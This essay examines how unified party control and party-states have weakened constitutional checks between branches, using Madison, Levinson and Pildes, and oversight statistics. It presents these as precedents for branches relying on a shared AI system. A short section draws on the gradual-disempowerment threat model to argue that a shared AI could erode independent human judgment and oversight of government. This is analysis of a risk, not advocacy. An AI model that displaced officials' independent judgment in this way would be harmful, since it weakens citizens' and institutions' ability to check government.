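# Unified party control and party-states as precedents for branches of government that share an AI system

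## What does it mean for branches to be separate in form but united in substance?

The separation of powers is the division of a government's work among institutions run by different people. In the United States, these are the three branches: Congress passes the laws, the president and the executive agencies carry them out, and the courts decide disputes under them. The communist states of the twentieth century had very different politics but similar institutions, with legislatures, ministries and courts that each had their own powers in law.

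Branches of government are separate in form but united in substance when they keep their names, staffs and legal powers but something else makes them act as one. In the best-known cases, a political party has united them by winning the presidency and the legislature together, by winning for decades, or by banning its rivals. A shared AI system could also unite them. If legislators, officials and judges all rely on the same system to weigh evidence and draft texts, the branches stay legally separate, but much of their reasoning comes from one source. To judge how far the history of parties is a guide to that situation, we need to know what the relations between branches are for and how parties changed them.

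### Separation and checks

Keeping the branches apart does not by itself restrain any of them. In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein divides the separation of powers into six prohibitions, because each of the three branches may not exercise the power of either of the other two. He notes that separation in this sense has nothing to do with checks and balances, which the American Constitution combines with it. A check is a power one branch holds to stop, expose or reverse what another branch does. A president's veto can stop a bill, a congressional inquiry can expose a corrupt contract, and a court can reverse an unlawful order.

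Separation and checks protect people in a similar way, by making more than one body agree. Sunstein's example is the criminal law. Congress can make something a crime, but the executive decides whether to prosecute anyone for it, so two layers of government have to agree before a citizen is in danger. He concedes that this protection depends on how institutions behave. If the executive is lazy, corrupt, or beholden to private groups, the second layer may only keep good laws from taking effect. The argument also assumes that the executive makes a separate decision "with its own incentives and traditions", in Sunstein's words. Without those, two approvals would still be required, but the second would add almost no protection.

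### What Madison expected

The classic account of how branches restrain each other comes from the Federalist essays, published in New York newspapers during the debate over ratifying the Constitution. Critics complained that the draft blended the branches. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), James Madison agreed that the accumulation of all powers "in the same hands" was dangerous. He called it the very definition of tyranny, whether the hands were one person's or many people's, and even if voters had chosen them. But he didn't think partial overlap destroyed liberty. In Britain, the model for the French theorist Montesquieu, the king could veto laws and appointed the judges. Madison thought liberty would be destroyed if the same people held the whole power of two branches.

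Madison then reviewed the American state constitutions. Maryland's declared that the three powers ought to be "forever separate and distinct", but let the legislature appoint the executive. Virginia's stated the principle even more pointedly and had much the same arrangement. Madison concluded that no state's drafters had adequately provided for maintaining in practice the separation they had set out on paper.

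Madison took up that gap between paper and practice in his next essay, *The Federalist 48* (1788). He argued that no branch should have "directly or indirectly, an overruling influence" over the others, and that "parchment barriers" would not prevent such influence. A party or an adviser would exert it indirectly. Madison relied mainly on Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia. Although the state had three departments throughout, its judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Jefferson observed that when the legislature took over their work, they were unlikely to resist and could not have resisted effectively.

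Madison proposed a remedy in *The Federalist 51* (1788). He argued that each branch must have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the members of the others. He made an exception for judges, whom other branches appoint, because a permanent post soon ends any feeling of dependence. He also argued that the people in each office need "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the other branches, so that ambition is "made to counteract ambition".

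Madison's mechanism requires very little virtue. A senator who wants to be important wants the Senate to be important. If the president takes over one of the Senate's powers, the senator loses something personally and will fight for it out of self-interest. When officials in every office do the same, their self-interest is more or less enough to protect the constitution.

Madison's system of checks works only while politicians' ambitions are tied to their offices, and it fails if a senator's career depends more on the president's success than on the Senate's standing. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes built their critique of Madison on parties, in an article that stirred controversy months before it appeared, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. Madison had considered majorities that share an interest, but in Federalist 51 he explained that he didn't fear them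 much because the United States was so large, and contained so many interests and sects, that a majority of the whole society could seldom combine for anything except justice and the general good. He relied on the country's size to keep any one group from controlling every branch, and considered it improbable that a national party would win every election at once.

### Three conditions of a working check

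A check works only when an office has the legal power to act, a motive to use that power, and its own judgment of whether something is wrong. These three conditions are a way to compare cases and have no standing in constitutional law.

- **Legal power.** A president without a veto cannot stop a bill, however bad the president thinks it is.
- **Motive.** A committee chair who could summon the president's aides, but whose re-election depends on the president's popularity, may never send the summons.
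- **Own judgment.** A judge who asks whether a regulation is lawful, and takes the answer from the adviser who assured the agency that it was, may have both the power and the will to strike it down and still see nothing wrong with it.

Legal power and motive correspond to Madison's "means" and "motives". The best founding-era source on judgment is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 73* (1788), which defends the presidential veto. Critics had asked why one man should be wiser than a whole legislature. Hamilton replied that the president need not be wiser, because the danger of error shrinks the more often people examine a measure and the more their situations differ. Bad views might mislead each part of the government at different times, but he thought it "far less probable" that they would mislead every part at once on the same subject.

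Hamilton's case for the veto is an argument about probability, and it depends on reviewers' mistakes being at least partly independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three take their view from a single source that misses it one time in ten, they all miss it one time in ten, and the second and third reviews add only delay. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, and Hamilton's case weakens as they rely more on the same source, even if each of them is honest and hard-working.

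Hamilton noticed a version of this problem in New York, where judges sat with the governor on a council that reviewed bills before they became law. The federal Convention did not copy the arrangement, and Hamilton guessed at two reasons. The first concerns judgment, since judges who had already given an opinion on a bill might be biased when the same law came before them in court. The second, which is closer to motive, is that judges who often worked with the executive might be drawn into its politics.

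Judgment, the third condition, seems to be separate from motive, the second, though the two are related. An official with a strong enough motive may well seek a second opinion, and rival politicians do hire rival experts. But officials have to suspect an error before they pay someone to look for it, and they tend to be less suspicious when they share a source of advice. Madison also distinguished bad judgment from bad motives. In *The Federalist 62* (1788), he wrote that many blunders of the American governments had come "from the heads rather than the hearts" of those responsible. That was part of his case for a Senate, which he wanted to be as unlike the House as it could be while still working with it.

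An unused check has not necessarily failed. The branches may agree because the policy is sound, or the threat of the check may be enough. Hamilton expected the veto to have a "silent" force because people who expect obstruction will often hold back from what they would otherwise rush into. Counting vetoes or investigations is therefore not enough to establish whether a check still works. It is more informative to compare periods when the legal power was the same but something else changed.

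### How a party unites the branches

American elections provide such comparisons every few years. Government is unified when the president's party controls both chambers of Congress, and divided when a rival party controls at least one. USAFacts' *Divided government definition* cites the Congress of 2025–2027 as an example of unified government, with Republicans holding the presidency, 220 of 435 House seats and 53 of 100 Senate seats. Just after the 2024 election, the Star-Telegram used House records to count 48 periods of unified government and 38 of divided government since 1857.

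The current period of unified party control is about to end. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes President Trump's second term up to that point as "largely unrestrained" and predicts that both chambers will open investigations once the new Congress sits in January 2027. The new Congress will have the same constitutional powers as the current one, but journalists expect it to be more willing to use them.

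Judicial appointments provide firmer evidence. According to USAFacts, since 1993 the Senate has confirmed a median of 73% of federal appeals court nominees in Congresses where the president's party held the Senate, and 44% where the other party did. The Senate had the same constitutional power to refuse a nominee either way. Presidents may choose different nominees when they face a hostile Senate, so the gap can't be attributed to senators' motives alone.

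A party that controls both the presidency and Congress can still be divided. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in January 2021, but Mesa recalls that President Biden's Build Back Better plan then collapsed in a fight among Democrats. A shared party weakens a check more when it is cohesive, meaning that its members want the same things and vote together.

Party control also takes two stronger forms, the dominant party and the party-state. A dominant party keeps winning elections for many years, but opponents may legally compete, so voters can still, at least in principle, end its rule. In a party-state, one party directs all state organs and no rival may legally compete for power.

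### Why compare a party with an AI system

A shared AI system is one AI model, or several very similar ones, that more than one branch relies on for analysis, drafting or decisions. How much branches already share AI in this way needs separate evidence. The worry about sharing comes from a broader argument about states.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but that states' need for people may matter more. States have always needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers, and write, interpret and enforce the law, and people in those posts can use discretion or refuse an order. States that need their citizens less, such as those that live on oil revenue, have less reason to listen to them. AI could reduce this need everywhere by doing the work of taxpayers, soldiers and officials at once. This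 would not require a coup. In the milder version of the paper's scenario, democratic procedures continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and "what the law even is". The paper's case for this danger rests on incentives and historical analogy, not measurement.

Separate branches offer little protection against an AI system's mistakes if that system answers the questions of both legislature and court and also advises the agency whose conduct is in dispute. This is an inference from Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that the economy, culture and the state will check one another but do not discuss a legislature checking an executive, or a court checking either. The inference is a small step, since the first two of the three things they imagine politicians asking are a legislature's business and the last is a court's.

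The table sets this case beside the three kinds of party rule. The entries are suspicions to test against the record.

| Case | Legal power to act | Motive to use it | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified government | Intact? | Weakened, more so in a cohesive party? | Mostly intact? |
| Dominant party | Worn down over the years? | Weak for as long as the party keeps winning? | Narrowed as the party fills more posts? |
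| Party-state | Intact on paper only? | Gone? | Gone wherever the party decides first? |
| Shared AI system | Intact? | Intact? | Weakened or gone? |

If the suspicions are right, an ordinary ruling party mainly weakens officials' motive to check another branch, while a shared AI system mainly weakens their judgment about when a check is needed. A senator who protects a president of the same party may know that something is wrong, whereas one whose AI system has missed the problem does not know and might have been willing to act. The party-state is the closer precedent on this point because its ruling party may have supplied officials' judgment as well as their motive.

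The party cases are evidence about what happens to a legislature or a court when its powers remain in law but nobody uses them, how long that can last, and whether the powers can be revived. But only studies of AI systems and the people who use them can show whether a shared system makes legislators, officials and judges agree when they otherwise would not.

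## How does a shared party switch off checks that the constitution left in place?

The best-known answer comes from Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes's article *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Harvard Law Review, June 2006). They accept Madison's premise that officials act largely out of self-interest, but reject his next step, in which an officeholder's interest becomes "connected with the constitutional rights of the place". They argue that Madison never explained what would create that connection, and that elections soon connected officials to their parties instead.

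### From a politician's career to a branch's behavior

Congress defends its powers only when enough of its 535 members find the fight worth having, and often they don't. A member who spends a year fighting the White House for documents gives up time, uses up favors and angers supporters, while any gain in the standing of Congress is shared by all 535 members and their successors. People tend to put too little effort into a benefit they would have to share with others who did nothing for it, a problem the economist Mancur Olson made famous. Madison's ambitious senator may well want a powerful Senate, but a slightly stronger Senate adds very little to one senator's importance.

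Voters reward politicians for their positions on taxes, wars and health care. Few punish a representative for letting the president make a decision that belonged to Congress, particularly if they liked the decision. Voters also judge many candidates mainly by party label, so an unpopular president hurts other candidates of the same party. Levinson and Pildes conclude that these incentives left officials "largely indifferent to the powers and interests of the branches per se".

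If that is right, the branches will compete when rival parties hold them and cooperate when one party holds them all. The same constitution then produces at least two systems of separated powers, one under divided government and one under unified government, and voters can switch between them without amending it. Pildes made this case again in a 2007 lecture. The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarizes his argument that the central dynamic of government is competition between parties, not between branches. By the Star-Telegram's count, unified government has been more common than divided government since 1857.

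A shared party can stop a check from being used in two ways, and only the second is worrying in itself. The first is that members may agree with the president. A Congress that passes the president's tax bill because most members campaigned on the same tax cut has not neglected anything. The second is that members share the president's electoral fate, which gives them a reason to hold back even when they disagree. Suppose a committee chair learns that a cabinet secretary steered a contract to a friend. The chair disapproves and has the power to call a hearing. But the hearing would fill the news for weeks, and the party might lose its majority and the chair the committee. Raising the matter privately with the White House avoids that risk, so the chair no longer has a motive to call the hearing.

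Unlike many people who complain about a passive Congress, Levinson and Pildes explain its passivity without assuming that its members have bad character. A 2006 column by the journalist David Broder, quoted on the law blog Balkinization (2006), reported that the Congress scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein thought it needed "men and women committed to Congress as an institution". But new members would face the same incentives as the old ones, and if the party thesis is correct, most would behave in much the same way.

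Constitutional lawyers had mostly ignored parties. Elizabeth Magill's *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* explained that the conventional analysis relied on putting different powers in different branches and keeping those branches in balance. Magill criticized both mechanisms. Levinson and Pildes added a reason to doubt the second, which is that a balance between two institutions means little when the same party controls both.

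### Cohesion decides how strong the effect is

The New Deal Democrats, whom Levinson and Pildes also discuss, are the standard American example of a party that won both elected branches but failed to unite them. After the 1936 election, Franklin Roosevelt's party held more than three-quarters of the Senate. In 1937 he asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his programs, and the Senate blocked the plan. The party contained northern liberals and southern conservatives who agreed on little. Many of the southerners voted with Republicans against later New Deal measures. Roosevelt campaigned against several of his Democratic opponents in the 1938 primaries, but most of them won.

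In 1937 the president faced something like a hostile majority on some of the questions he cared about most, even though the government was, by party label, as unified as any in American history. Southern Democratic senators could defy him safely because their voters didn't choose senators based on what they thought of the president, and the national party could do little to a politician with secure local support.

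Those conditions have largely disappeared. Conservative southerners moved to the Republican Party in the decades after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, and liberal Republicans became rare. In *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (2011), Pildes described a separation between the two parties more radical than any since the late nineteenth century, with each party in Congress becoming a "purer and purer" version of itself. The parties have become more cohesive and have also polarized, meaning that they have moved further apart, so politicians have more to lose by helping the other side. A senator who thinks the opposition would ruin the country, and not just that it is mistaken, will put up with a great deal before embarrassing a president of the same party.

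The thesis is therefore conditional. It predicts a weak effect in 1937 and a strong one today, so knowing that one party holds the presidency and Congress is not enough to predict how strong the effect will be.

### Justice Jackson's warning

Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson made the central point half a century before Levinson and Pildes, in his concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman feared that a strike would stop steel production and ordered his commerce secretary to seize the mills. The Court rejected the seizure on June 2, 1952. According to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*, Jackson's concurrence has become the Court's most enduring framework for judging executive power. It treats a president's authority as greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain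 when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

Toward the end of the opinion, Jackson described a gap between the president's "paper powers and his real powers". He attributed it to the growth of federal power, the whole nation's part in choosing the president, and the president's access to the public, which nobody else in public life can match. He also wrote that party "loyalties and interests, sometimes more binding than law," extend the president's control into the other branches, so that a president may often win as a party leader "what he cannot command under the Constitution".

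This passage creates a difficulty for the framework in the same opinion. Under the framework, approval by Congress strengthens the president's case, which makes sense if Congress has made up its own mind. But if party loyalty extends the president's control into Congress, its approval is partly the president's own doing. Jackson did not resolve this, and perhaps thought a court couldn't, since he admitted that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

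The steel seizure case only partly supports the party thesis. Truman twice reported the seizure to a Congress in which his fellow Democrats held both chambers, and Congress took no action, which fits the thesis. But he or Roosevelt had appointed every justice on the Court that ruled against him, and Justice Jackson had been Roosevelt's attorney general. Party ties had not given the president control of the Court, at least not in June 1952. Levinson and Pildes base their argument on electoral ties, which federal judges lack because they serve for life and never face voters, so the argument is mainly about Congress and the president.

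In *Party Government* (1942), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote of parties emptying public offices of their contents. The officeholder keeps the title, the staff and the signature, while the real decision moves to a place the constitution does not mention. But Schattschneider thought American parties were too weak, and he wanted them to do more of this.

### The case for letting a party unite the branches

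Many serious people have wanted parties to overcome the separation of powers. Woodrow Wilson, then a political scientist, argued in the 1880s that dividing power among so many hands made it irresponsible. When a policy fails, the president blames Congress, the House blames the Senate, and voters can't tell who deserves to lose. Wilson admired British cabinet government, where blame is easy to place. He later came to think the president could unite the American system by leading both party and nation, and he wrote that the office "is anything he has the sagacity and force to make it". Jackson quoted that line in *Youngstown* as a reason not to give presidents more power.

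In 1950, a committee of the American Political Science Association, chaired by Schattschneider, set out the full program. In *The Need for Greater Party Responsibility*, the first part of its report, it called for parties that commit themselves to programs and have enough cohesion to carry them out. The party in power would answer to voters for the whole government, including "the consequences of inaction as well as action", and a united opposition would criticize it and offer an alternative. The committee particularly disliked coalitions that cut across party lines, such as the one that had frustrated Roosevelt, because afterwards it was "next to impossible to hold either party responsible".

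On this view, democracy is working as it should when Congress rarely challenges the president under unified government. Voters chose a program, the party is carrying it out, and the next election is the check. The argument is serious, because a check that any faction can use to block anything also protects existing arrangements, good or bad, and voters who have elected the same party to every office can fairly expect change.

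The committee's argument depends on two assumptions, however. The first is that voters will know enough to judge. Voters at an election held every two or four years can punish a corrupt contract only if somebody has exposed it. Under unified government, the people with the power to demand the documents belong to the party that would suffer, so the opposition and the press have to find out in other ways. The second assumption is that stronger parties would stay moderate. The committee predicted that clearer programs would not make the parties differ more sharply, and that no "ideological wall" would rise between them, because the American electorate had no real ideological division. Pildes's account of Congress sixty years later describes more or less the opposite. The parties became cohesive, as the reformers wanted, but also so hostile to each other that it is much riskier for a party's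 own members to admit that it has done something wrong.

Britain is the model that both Wilson and the committee's critics had in mind. In a Westminster, or British-style parliamentary, system, the prime minister and cabinet sit in Parliament and must keep the confidence of its majority. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian journalist, called the "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative power the efficient secret of the English constitution. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger attributed this fusion to the party. Parliament and government, he wrote in 1954, are "like two machines driven by the same motor". He compared this arrangement to a single-party system, in which the executive and legislature are likewise facades. The law professor Stephen Gardbaum quotes both writers in *Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges* and explains that the majority holds together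 because its members "sink or swim together", since one election decides both who sits in the legislature and who governs.

British citizens did not lose their liberty when the executive and the legislature fused, which is a strong reason not to treat one-party control of both as tyranny in itself. Duverger's comparison with single-party systems leaves out the opposition party, which may win the next election. But the fusion has had drawbacks, as people inside the system have acknowledged. In 1976 Lord Hailsham, a former Lord Chancellor, popularized the phrase "elective dictatorship" for what a British government with a majority can do. Gardbaum considers the loss of real accountability to parliament a major reason why many parliamentary countries have, for the first time, given their courts power to review the government's acts and laws. These countries added a check outside the legislature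 after letting the one inside it weaken. Gardbaum also notes that Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey before 2017, used the ordinary concentration of power in a parliamentary majority to undermine independent institutions. In those cases the ruling party weakened the outside checks too, and the next election became a less dependable remedy.

### Officials who stay loyal to their institution

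Officials sometimes put their branch or department ahead of their party, and if they did so regularly, it would count against the party thesis. In March 2004 two senior White House officials went to the hospital bed of John Ashcroft, the attorney general, to get him to sign a renewal of a domestic surveillance program. Ashcroft was a conservative Republican serving a Republican president, but he refused because he believed the program was legally flawed. His deputy, James Comey, supported him. In 2011 two lawyers whom President Obama had appointed, one at the Defense Department and one at the Justice Department, told him that he needed approval from Congress to continue air strikes in Libya. He overruled them. In 2012 Chief Justice John Roberts, a Republican appointee, voted to uphold Obama's health care law, reportedly after changing his mind. Many observers thought he was protecting the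 Court's reputation, though nobody outside the Court can be sure of his reasons.

Besides being loyal, Ashcroft, the government lawyers and Roberts all held appointed posts and worked in professions with their own standards. A lawyer who signs a bad legal opinion loses standing among other lawyers, whatever the president thinks. Members of Congress have no comparable profession, and they must win reelection to keep their seats.

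Madison expected members of Congress to defend the power of their institution. That motive does exist, but it plays a part in only a minority of the changes Congress has made to its own organization, and the clearest cases date from a period when the parties were far less cohesive. In the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, Congress cut its committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, and gave each a clear field of government to supervise. Many members lost a chairmanship or a committee seat, but Democrats and Republicans both supported the act, arguing that the executive had grown while Congress stood still. The political scientist Eric Schickler examined 42 changes that Congress made to its own organization between 1889 and 1990, and found that concern for the power of Congress or one of its chambers played a part in at least nine.

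Politicians' talk about institutional duty is weaker evidence than actions that hurt their own interests. When a deadlocked Supreme Court left Obama's immigration program blocked in 2016, the Republican Speaker of the House, Paul Ryan, celebrated a victory for Congress's powers under Article I, but it was also a victory for Republicans over a Democratic president. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) uses the term "situational constitutionalists" for members of Congress who invoke the separation of powers only when the other party holds the White House. The piece accepts Levinson and Pildes's description of such conflicts but argues that they reveal a breakdown of the system, because in a working system members would protect the power of Congress by virtue of belonging to it. This disagreement is about how members ought to behave, so it doesn't undermine the prediction about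 how they will behave.

Institutional loyalty narrows Levinson and Pildes's party thesis but doesn't overturn it. Career officials, government lawyers and judges may keep resisting a president of their own party for reasons that the pair's account of elections doesn't capture. The thesis remains strongest for the elected politicians who hold the powers to legislate and investigate.

### Factions inside the ruling party

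Gregory Elinson, a law professor, raised a different objection, that conflict within a party can partly substitute for conflict between parties. Writing on Balkinization (2020), he pointed to the Republicans' attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law. In 2017 they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and had promised repeal for years. The most conservative members wanted to repeal the whole law, while moderates insisted on a replacement that would keep their constituents insured. Repeal failed repeatedly, and the party eventually agreed only on ending the penalty for going without insurance.

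Disagreements within a party can also weaken Congress when the president's opponents control it. After Democrats won the House in 2018, disagreements among them delayed an impeachment inquiry into President Trump for months and limited the charges they brought. In *The Merits of Faction*, an early version of his argument, Elinson therefore calls unified and divided government "fundamentally incomplete" guides to conflict between the branches. Considering party cohesion as well as party control gives four situations instead of two.

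| | The majority party in Congress holds together | The majority party in Congress splits |
|---|---|---|
| **The president belongs to it** | The president's program passes and checks go largely unused | Some of the president's bills fail, as in 2017 |
| **The president belongs to the rival party** | Congress obstructs and investigates | Congress hesitates, as in 2019 |

Elinson's *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (2023) argues that partisanship is largely a product of rules and money, not the fixed identity that scholars take it for. Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor, so they can block any that would divide their members. They also raise large sums for loyal candidates, although American campaign finance lets a rebel with rich donors survive without their help. Changing those rules would change how cohesive the parties are, and therefore how well the branches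 check each other. Elinson thinks the looseness of American parties has helped protect the republic.

Elinson's own test case shows how strong party cohesion can be. After Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, several Republican senators were uneasy about confirming a successor just before an election, and Elinson, writing at the time, considered the outcome doubtful. The Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett the next month, with only one Republican voting against her. Elinson had also anticipated that the party might unite, and suggested that the interesting question would then be why judicial appointments unite a party that health care had split.

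Factions are also limited in what they can check. Three unhappy senators can defeat a repeal bill just by withholding their votes. Exposing something the executive has already done takes subpoenas and hearings, which normally require a committee majority, so dissenters can't easily open an investigation unless they are willing to side with the opposition against their own chair. Factions are thus a better safeguard against a president's legislation than against a president's conduct in office. We can learn little from failed bills about whether oversight has survived under unified government, and counts of investigations are a better test.

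### The voting rules behind the parties

Levinson and Pildes take two national parties as given, while Gardbaum asks what produces the parties in *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* (2017). He argues that party and electoral systems can fuse powers that a constitution separates, and can also separate powers that it fuses. For example, a parliamentary government is supposed to control its legislature, but proportional representation gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes, so often no party has a majority and the cabinet has to bargain with its partners over every important bill.

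Presidential systems vary just as much. Gardbaum's later chapter notes that every country with a purely presidential system except the United States and the Philippines elects its legislature by proportional representation. Often no party has a majority there, so the president has to find votes bill by bill. This removes much of the danger that the legislature will merely follow the president, but it can also lead to paralysis. Some Latin American presidents have responded to paralysis by seizing power.

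Power may be most concentrated in systems that have both a powerful elected president and a prime minister who answers to parliament. When one party wins the presidency and a parliamentary majority, its leader is in effect head of state, head of government and head of the majority, a combination Gardbaum calls "super-presidentialism". France made unified control more likely in 2002, when it began holding parliamentary elections soon after the presidential one. For twenty years each new president won a parliamentary majority. The timing doesn't guarantee one, though. In 2022 Emmanuel Macron's party lost its majority less than two months after he was re-elected.

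Unified government is looser in the United States than in Westminster systems for a related reason. A British member of parliament who votes against the government on a question of confidence may bring it down and lose their seat in the election that follows. An American president serves a fixed term and doesn't need the confidence of Congress to stay in office. Senator Joe Manchin could block parts of President Biden's program without putting the Democrats out of the White House, so he risked less by dissenting than a British member would have.

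Under Gardbaum's argument, the party thesis still holds for the United States, but as a description of one electoral system and not a law of politics. The argument also helps explain how long the effect lasts. Americans elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate halfway through each presidential term, so a party that wins the presidency and both chambers has to defend that control two years later, which Republicans failed to do in November 2026.

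## What does the American record show about oversight when one party holds Congress and the presidency?

Investigations are a good test of whether party ties weaken the motive to check a president, because they face few other obstacles. A law restraining the president usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, plus either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. An investigation needs only a committee chair who wants one and a committee majority that agrees. Every Senate committee has had the power to issue subpoenas since 1946 and every House committee since 1974, so a lack of legal power seldom explains a chair's decision not to investigate a scandal. If Levinson and Pildes are right, investigations should become rarer when one party holds Congress and the presidency, and the drop should be largest when the parties are most cohesive.

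### More than a century of hearings

Political scientists Eric Schickler and Douglas Kriner identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, which together took up nearly 12,000 days of hearings. They report in Good Authority, a political science site, that Congress was consistently more willing to investigate under divided government, and that the gap was wider when the parties were further apart. The parties were deeply polarized from 1898 to 1936 and have been growing more polarized since 1981. Between those periods, southern Democrats and Republicans often voted together, and Congress routinely investigated presidents from the majority party. Democratic committee chairmen Martin Dies and Howard Smith investigated New Deal agencies, and another, J. William Fulbright, challenged Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam.

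The pattern fits the party thesis, including the condition about cohesion. But three eras are a very small sample, and much besides polarization changed between them, such as the size of the executive branch and of committee staffs. The most famous inquiry of the first era also breaks the pattern. In the 1920s a Republican Senate investigated President Harding's interior secretary for leasing a government oil reserve at Teapot Dome without competitive bidding. A Democrat, Thomas Walsh, led the inquiry, but a Republican, Robert La Follette, had proposed it. La Follette was at odds with his party's leaders and had his own following in Wisconsin, which gave him much the same freedom to act that southern Democrats later had.

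David Parker and Matthew Dull covered a shorter period, 1947 to 2004, and measured how often Congress investigated, for how many days, and how many pages it published. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond*, they found more frequent and longer investigations under divided government in the House but not in the Senate. Kriner and Liam Schwartz found the effect in both chambers between 1946 and 2006, so the Senate result depends on how researchers count. Parker and Dull also found that popular presidents face fewer investigations, which complicates the comparison a little because unified control often coincides with a new president's honeymoon period.

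In *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), Parker and Dull found that House committees conducted more investigations if they were partisan or if their laws gave agencies broad discretion, and fewer if they mainly distributed benefits to members' districts.

The years 2019 to 2022 allow a closer comparison, because Democrats held the House throughout while the presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, counted 405 House hearings on the executive branch in the two years under Trump and 323 in the two under Biden, a fall of about 20%. The House also held fewer hearings overall, so the share devoted to oversight fell only from 22% to 19%. Committees sent the executive about three times as many letters demanding information under Trump as under Biden, though the pandemic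 had inflated the Trump-era count by pushing work from hearings into letters.

The committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol sent more than 30% of House committees' oversight letters in 2021. It mainly examined the conduct of the previous president and his officials, so the fall in scrutiny of the sitting administration would look steeper without its letters.

The Lugar Center, a Washington research group, grades committees by how many oversight hearings they hold compared with their usual pace. The table uses the grades from its *Compare Committees Over Congresses* for the 17 House committees covered there.

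| Congress | House majority | President | House Oversight Committee's grade | House committees with an A or A− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Democratic | Democratic | F | 10 of 17 |
| 2011–12 | Republican | Democratic | D | 9 of 17 |
| 2013–14 | Republican | Democratic | A | 6 of 17 |
| 2015–16 | Republican | Democratic | A | 8 of 17 |
| 2017–18 | Republican | Republican | D | 1 of 17 |
| 2019–20 | Democratic | Republican | A | 9 of 17 |
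| 2021–22 | Democratic | Democratic | F | 1 of 17 |

The Oversight Committee, whose main job is to investigate the executive, never earned a grade above D when its majority shared the president's party, whether Democratic or Republican. Under the same president in 2019–20, committees in the Democratic House earned nine A's, while those in the Republican Senate received seven F's, according to The Lugar Center's *Lugar Center Issues New Report Card for Congressional Oversight*. The exception was 2009–10, when most House committees held plenty of hearings on agencies run by their own party's president.

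### Do voters supply the motive?

These comparisons show that investigations vary with party control, but not that elections are the reason. The 17th Amendment, ratified in 1913, offers a way to test whether they are. It let voters elect senators, whom state legislatures had chosen until then. Voters had always elected the House. If politicians investigate rival presidents to win votes, divided government should have increased House investigations both before and after 1913, but Senate investigations only after.

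*Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* (Lowande and Peck, 2015) examined 353 investigations of alleged misconduct or gross inefficiency between 1789 and 1927. Before the Seventeenth Amendment introduced the direct election of senators, divided government raised the chance that the Senate would investigate a given department in a given year by a statistically insignificant one percentage point. After the amendment, it raised that chance by 23 points. For the House, the effect rose from 5 points to 26. The House increase partly reflects how rare investigations were in the early republic. When Lowande and Peck dropped the years before 1893, the House's pre-amendment effect rose to 13 points, while the Senate's stayed near zero.

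The evidence from this clever design is weaker than those numbers suggest, because between 1913 and 1926 a rival party controlled the Senate in only one Congress, that of 1919–21, when Republicans faced Woodrow Wilson. The First World War had just ended, leaving them an unusual amount to investigate. Lowande and Peck adjust for federal spending, but they still have only one such Congress to study. When they counted investigations per year instead of looking department by department, the estimated increase in the Senate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

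*Investigating the President* (Kriner and Schickler 2014) compared 3,507 hearings on alleged executive misconduct from 1953 to 2006 with monthly polls, and found that more days of hearings lowered the president's approval rating. Another 9,761 hearings, which examined the executive without alleging misconduct, had no such effect. A scandal might hurt a president whether or not Congress holds hearings, so Kriner and Schickler also ran a survey experiment. The same charges did more damage when respondents were told that a congressional committee was making them. A committee chair from the president's party who opens a misconduct inquiry is therefore likely to hurt the ticket they will run on.

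### Evidence that party control matters less

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) raised the most influential doubts about whether unified control makes much difference. Mayhew listed 267 major laws enacted between 1946 and 1990 and found an average of 12.8 per Congress under unified government and 11.7 under divided government. He also listed the investigations of the executive that made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days, and found them about equally common under unified and divided government.

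Critics of Mayhew's count of laws argued that it measured only what passed. Sarah Binder estimated how much of each Congress's agenda failed, and found more deadlock under divided government. William Howell and three colleagues sorted laws more finely by importance and estimated that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%. Neither result is very direct evidence about checks on the president, because a president who signs a major law under divided government may have had to bargain for it. In that case, the rival Congress passed major legislation and also restrained the president effectively.

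Mayhew's finding on investigations is the more serious challenge to the party thesis. But his period falls almost entirely in decades when the parties were loose coalitions, and Kriner and Schickler's longer record shows that Congress investigated administrations of the majority's own party in those same decades. A test confined to those years was likely to find a weak party effect even if the thesis is correct. His threshold also excludes anything that didn't become a national scandal, including hearings that a chair kept small.

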